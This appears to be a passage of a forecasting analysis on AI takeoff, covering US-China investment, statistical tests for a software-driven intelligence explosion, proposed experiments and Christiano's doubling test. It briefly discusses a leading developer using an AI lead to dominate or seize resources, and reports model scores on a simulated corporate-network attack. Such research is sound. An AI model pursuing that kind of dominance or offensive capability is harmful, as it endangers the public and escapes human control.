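In Arthur's model, the early leader's users would have attracted the later ones. But OpenRouter is unusually favourable to newcomers, because its customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy. Token counts also overstate the importance of cheap models compared with revenue figures. Large companies that build an AI system into their daily work might find switching much harder. If one developer's share of total revenue rose year after year, even when rivals offered equally good models for less, that would support the winner-take-all argument.

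AI investment is much more concentrated than AI capability. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports private AI investment of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1, although the best American model led by only 2.7 per cent. If computing power were divided in the same ratio, r were 0.5 and each country worked alone, American software would eventually be 23 times as efficient as Chinese software. A seven-month lead would make it only 1.9 times as efficient if efficiency tripled every year.

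Copying is a likely reason for the difference. But private investment is a poor measure of computing power, partly because it leaves out state support, and the software ratio might take many years to build up. The comparison still suggests that outspending a rival doesn't produce a proportional lead when knowledge spreads.

A shortage of chips seems to hold Chinese developers back. Kyle Chan testified to a US House committee in April 2026 that export controls and limited capital restrict Chinese developers' access to compute. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it had too little computing power. However, Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips.

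Among American companies, compute is becoming concentrated in a few large owners, and OpenAI's computing power grew faster than the world's total in 2024 and 2025. But a single winner would also have to outgrow the other large buyers. It would be strong evidence for the winner-take-all argument if one company's share of the world's AI chips kept rising while theirs fell, especially after it had taken a technical lead.

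### Turning a lead into dominance

A modest gap in general ability could still matter a great deal in a conflict. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 averaged 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one attempt out of ten, and the two best American models finished it in six and seven. However, UK AISI and CAISI ran this test without active defenders. The best open-weight model of the previous month had also reached only step 11, so an advantage in attack could disappear within months.

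Governments could also intervene. Christiano thought a company that dominated the economy was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to seize the world's resources by force. This objection is weaker if a government controls a leading developer, or if takeoff is too fast for officials to understand what is happening.

There are historical examples on both sides. Participants in Grace's discussion cited Cortés and Pizarro, who conquered empires with a few hundred Spanish soldiers each. Others replied that these conquests depended heavily on disease and large numbers of local allies. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it didn't use them to dominate the world, and the Soviet Union then built its own. That four-year monopoly was much longer than any gap yet measured between leading AI developers. In a fast takeoff, though, a lead of months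 could equal years of progress at the old pace.

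## Tests that could tell the cases apart

When r is close to 1, it is hard to tell whether it is above 1 by the obvious method of watching whether AI progress speeds up. If β = 1, the stock of chips is fixed and AI does all the research, then with an r of 1.1 each doubling of software efficiency raises its growth rate by only about 7 per cent. Efficiency has to double ten times, which is about a thousandfold improvement, before the growth rate doubles. With an r of 0.9, the same ten doublings halve the growth rate.

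### How long a trend takes to show

An observer need not wait for all ten. Suppose someone times each doubling of efficiency, with an independent error of about 30 per cent each time, and fits a straight line to the logarithms of those times. The line slopes down if r is 1.1 and up if r is 0.9, and the two slopes differ by 0.2 × ln 2, or 0.139 per doubling. After n doublings, the standard error of the measured slope is

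0.3 × √(12/(n³ − n))

A likelihood ratio measures how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. If the two slopes are d standard errors apart, a typical result favours the true value of r by a factor of e^(d²/2). The table shows how many doublings it takes for this factor to reach about 20, and how long those doublings would take if efficiency initially triples each year.

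| Error in each doubling time | Doublings needed | Years if r = 1.1 | Years if r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 7 | 3.6 | 5.5 |
| 50% | 10 | 4.7 | 8.8 |
| A factor of two | 13 | 5.6 | 12.9 |

Suppose a forecaster gives r = 1.1 a 30 per cent chance and r = 0.9 a 70 per cent chance, or odds of 3 to 7. A likelihood ratio of 20 in favour of 1.1 changes the odds to 60 to 7, which raises the probability of 1.1 to 90 per cent. A ratio of 20 in favour of 0.9 lowers it to 2 per cent. But after three doublings with a 30 per cent error, which is nearly two years of data, a typical ratio is only about 1.2. Evidence of that strength for 1.1 raises its probability from 30 to 35 per cent. Even after seven doublings, the data have about a one in nine chance of favouring the wrong value.

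Current measurements of efficiency are poor. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, but the figure ranges from 1-fold to 50-fold depending on which family of models is used to judge the effect of training compute. Some of this error would affect every doubling equally and so would not distort the trend. New chips are a bigger problem because they can speed up progress for years even when r is 0.9.

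Values further from the threshold are much easier to tell apart. With a 30 per cent error, three doublings would typically separate an r of 1.5 from 0.5 by a factor of about 200. The values hardest to distinguish also lead to fairly similar progress for several years, so not knowing which is true matters less for short-term plans.

### Alarms from benchmark scores

Ho and colleagues also tested how quickly their combined benchmark scale would reveal a sudden doubling in the pace of AI progress. In simulated data with moderate noise, their method detected it within two to three months. But it also raised false alarms in 38 per cent of simulations with no acceleration, so an alarm has a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.38, or about 2.6. If someone thought there was a 30 per cent chance that progress had doubled in speed, an alarm should raise that to 53 per cent at most. Ho and colleagues recommend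 treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

A real acceleration can also have causes other than AI doing research. By the same method, the pace rose 1.95-fold around April 2024, shortly before the first reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributes it to those models. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) suggests checking whether training or experimental compute changed pace at the same time, which could explain the acceleration.

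Counting discoveries avoids some of the problems with benchmarks. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes of slope in public records up to August. The discovery of security flaws had sped up sharply and mathematical results somewhat, but the pace of algorithmic improvement had not changed dramatically. That pace bears most directly on r, though companies probably keep their best algorithms private.

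METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked forecasters about a larger acceleration, in which effective compute would grow three times as fast for some two-year period before 2029. Experts gave a median probability of 20 per cent, and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, gave 8 per cent. Such an acceleration would be important, but it wouldn't show that the feedback loop had passed its threshold, because by the earlier formula G/(1 − S), a loop with two-thirds of the required strength eventually triples the pace.

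### Varying researchers and compute separately

Ho and Whitfill argued in 2025 that experiments would now be more useful than more statistical analysis of old data, because trends mix several causes. One of their proposals was to give researchers randomly assigned compute budgets and measure how many improvements they find. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying labour as well, which would help estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute.

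The changes would have to be large. The table shows how much research effort rises when labour grows and compute stays fixed, based on the earlier production function with equal weights.

| Labour multiplied by | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |

Doubling the number of researchers gives almost the same result at every σ. If progress is proportional to effort and similar teams' results vary by about 50 per cent, a trial that gave one group twice the labour of the other would need over 850 teams in each group to separate σ = 0.5 from σ = 1 with a typical likelihood ratio of 20. With ten times the labour, it would need about 10 teams in each group, but that would still take 550 researchers if an ordinary team had five people. Teams in one company also share ideas, which would blur the comparison, and people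 added suddenly may need longer than the trial to become useful.

Cunningham and colleagues mention a much cheaper substitute, which is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers could help estimate the weight of each input, but they would reveal little about σ, for the reason in the table's first row. They may also be unreliable, since METR's early trial showed that people can badly misjudge their own productivity.

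### AI labour as the input

AI makes larger changes practical, since a company can add a hundred AI researchers more easily than a hundred people. In the NanoGPT test described earlier, METR (2026) ran six long attempts by AI agents to speed up the program, at a cost of more than $10,000. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, though METR thought the project's maintainer would accept only about 70 per cent of the best models' changes.

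The design can't separate the effects of labour and compute. Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, so agents that worked longer also used more compute. METR thinks a better setup would cut costs considerably but probably wouldn't raise the largest speed-up the agents reached.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a larger experiment, with 153 runs by 18 models on a related NanoGPT task. Each run used eight H200 chips for up to eight days. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, the longest would cost about $4,600 in chips. Comparing models on identical hardware is a good way to study u, the research effort gained from one more point of capability. A cleaner test of σ would keep the model and chips the same and randomly vary the number of agents. Jaffe and Sherburn's extra-thinking test came close to this, but its results were inconclusive.

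NanoGPT is also tiny, taking under two minutes to train, and developers may have trained their models on it. In its favour, METR notes that Muon, a method for updating a model's weights during training, began as a NanoGPT improvement and is now widely used.

In trials with people, participants may refuse to work without AI. METR (2026) thinks such refusals probably made the speed-up in its second trial look too low. Comparing a newer model with an older one would make refusals less likely. It would also measure the benefit of extra capability, which Cunningham and colleagues want a trial to do.

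Their calibration gives such a trial a target. At the recent pace, models released four or five months apart differ by five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the loop to be self-sustaining, the better model must raise research output more than 2.2-fold if r is 1, but a 1.4-fold rise is enough if r is 2.1. The trial would have to cover whole research projects, not just coding, on a fixed compute budget.

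### Research with yesterday's chips

A company could also give a team today's AI but only as much computing power as the company had two years ago. If the team found improvements nearly as fast as everyone else, compute would be a weak bottleneck. The direct cost would be small because the company could keep using the remaining chips. But the team would already know what others had learned from larger experiments, so the test would understate the need for compute.

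The closest existing evidence comes from past innovations. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett) estimates the computing power used to develop 36 innovations in the language models LLaMA 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among innovations that used significant resources, compute requirements doubled every year. Even so, Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This is some evidence that r matters more than the compute shortage, but the estimates cover only successful ideas and may miss the compute that other researchers spent on failed ones.

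Ho and Whitfill also wanted tests of whether algorithms found in small training runs work in large ones. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues were a first step. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports a smaller test, in which combining three improvements that don't depend on scale made a small model about 3.5 times as efficient to train.

Repeating these experiments with larger models would improve estimates of r, but it would require very large training runs and might not settle the argument about an explosion. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that scale dependence can support either side, depending on one's other assumptions. Someone undecided about those assumptions should give a finding of scale dependence a likelihood ratio near 1.

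### What companies could publish

AI companies already hold much of the data that outsiders need. Cunningham and colleagues list what the companies could share, and most items relate to one term of the condition r × u × v > 1.

| Data | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| Training compute of models released since 2024 | Growth of software efficiency, the top half of r |
| Researchers and engineers, by seniority | Growth of research input, the bottom half of r |
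| Spending on experimental compute, by area and year | Research input, and how tightly compute limits research |
| Spending on running AI for research | Research input, and u |
| Total research spending, with an index of input prices | A second estimate of research input |
| Share of technical advances that AI produced | u |
| Results of AI, people and mixed teams on real training problems, by cost | u |
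| Efficiency gains measured at several scales | v, separately from the effect of more compute |
| Effect of better AI on revenue and financing costs | e, the strength of the loop through money |

Training compute should come first, because Tadepalli found that efficiency growth is the largest source of uncertainty about an explosion, and because it is a single number per model. Spending on running AI for research would come next. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on it, but a company could publish it as a share of its research budget without revealing what the AI worked on.

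Data on automation alone would be less informative because, as Naam argued, companies may need more automation just to maintain the current pace. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that public evidence comes largely from researchers with an incentive to emphasise AI's contribution, while the most useful records, such as internal productivity data, stay private. An auditor with access to those records could publish the growth rates and budget shares without releasing the underlying documents.

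### A published list of signposts

Forecasters can say in advance what would change their minds. *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, a LessWrong post from January 2026, does this for returns to research labour, compute bottlenecks and diminishing returns.

| Evidence | Strength given in the post |
|---|---|
| Progress keeps accelerating after chip supply nears its limits | Strong |
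| A good randomised study finds compounding gains from labour | Strong |
| Academics or Chinese companies with little compute keep making large contributions | Strong |
| Methods from small experiments carry over to large models | Strong |
| Companies make up for less compute with talent | Medium |
| AI coders greatly raise productivity | Weaker |
| Mathematical or conceptual work proves useful for AI | Weak |
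| Algorithmic progress hardly slows over the next few years | Relatively weak |

The first item is the most useful, because a limit on chips would remove the main alternative explanation for acceleration. The post gives less weight to coding because judgement about what to research will probably be the main constraint after full automation. Evidence about diminishing returns is weak because today's progress is a poor guide to how hard future ideas will be to find. According to the post, fairly decisive evidence should arrive by 2030.

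Some of the stronger signs are harder to interpret than the list suggests. Chinese companies may get part of their progress by training on American models' output, and that part would not show that research needs little compute. Muon supports the claim that results from small experiments carry over to larger ones, but researchers already knew about it when the post appeared, so forecasters should already have included it in their starting estimates.

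The list also contains only evidence for a fast takeoff, so readers have to work out what to conclude if none of it appears. Suppose someone gives an explosion a 30 per cent chance, thinks a certain sign has a one in four chance of appearing, and would raise their estimate to 60 per cent if it did. To be consistent, they must lower their estimate to 20 per cent if the sign hasn't appeared by its deadline, but without a deadline there is no point at which they have to do so.

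One commenter on the post argued that an explosion may depend on some mental ability that people can't scale up but a later AI could. If so, an AI's failure to start an explosion shows only that this AI had too little of the ability. The post's author replied that early AI researchers will probably resemble a large human workforce, so low returns at that stage should count against an explosion. The reply is right about an explosion soon after automation. Under the commenter's argument, the probability of an explosion can fall gradually, but the commenter names no result that would refute the argument.

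### Christiano's doubling test

In 2018 Paul Christiano proposed a test based on world output. Takeoff is "slow" if output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with roughly 3 per cent now.

The test uses public data and gives a clear answer, but it doesn't show whether growth is self-sustaining. If each doubling of world output takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, the result is "slow" whenever that fraction is at least a quarter. In the growth equation, this includes every exponent p up to 3, so growth with p = 2 counts as slow even though it would reach infinity in finite time. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects to the name partly because a "slow" takeoff could finish sooner than a "fast" one.

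The opposite mistake is also possible. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. AI could improve gradually for years while its part was too small to affect total output much. Suppose the AI part starts out tiny and grows at a constant rate, while the rest grows by 3 per cent a year. If the AI part triples every year, the test gives "slow". If it quadruples every year, world output rises by only about 67 per cent in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins, so the test gives "fast", even though neither part's growth rate has increased.

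One commenter on the objection to the name expects that a software explosion on short timelines would produce very superhuman AI before world growth reached even 25 per cent a year. In that case, the test's result would come too late to serve as a warning. The test is best used as a direct measure of how abruptly AI changes the economy.

### Tests for each argument

The date AGI arrives would be only modest evidence about the claim about dates. In the earlier example of a sudden slowdown, AGI had a 2.5 per cent chance of arriving in 2032, compared with 10 per cent if inputs had kept growing at today's pace. Its arrival that year would therefore favour steady growth over a slowdown by 4 to 1. Measuring the growth of compute and research staff tests the claim more directly and gives results every year.

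The table lists what would count for and against each argument. "Nothing" means that the prediction is too loose for any result to refute.

| Argument | Decisive quantity | Current estimate | Result that would support it | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone can sustain an explosion | r, with chips fixed | Central values mostly 0.8 to 1.9 | Doubling times shrink over seven or more doublings after AI takes over research | Doubling times lengthen over the same range |
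| Middling progress is unstable | How far the pace drifts from steady growth | Not yet observable | With chips fixed, the pace more than doubles or halves within ten doublings | The pace stays within a factor of two for ten doublings |
| The loop already sustains itself | r × u × v | Mostly 0.1 to 0.6 | Five more capability points raise research output more than 2.2-fold, with r at least 1 | They raise it less than 1.4-fold, with r at most 2.1 |
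| Compute shortages prevent an explosion | σ, and whether experiments get cheaper | σ from −0.10 to 2.58 | Ten times the AI labour on fixed chips less than doubles progress, and better software doesn't help | Progress more than triples and keeps rising with a hundred times the labour |
| AGI comes by about 2030 or much later | Growth of compute and research staff | Compute still growing several-fold a year | Growth falls sharply around 2030 without AGI | Growth continues at today's pace to 2035 without AGI |
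| One developer pulls away | Capability gap as the leader speeds up | About 3 months between leading US companies | The gap in points keeps widening on private tests | The leader's pace doubles but the gap in points stays level or shrinks |
| Takeoff is slow in Christiano's sense | World output | Growth of about 3% a year | A four-year doubling comes first | A one-year doubling comes first |
| Some later AI will start an explosion | None given | None | An explosion | Nothing, without a date or level of ability |
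| Returns will fall below 1 eventually | None given | None | A lasting slowdown with chips fixed | Nothing, without a date or level of ability |
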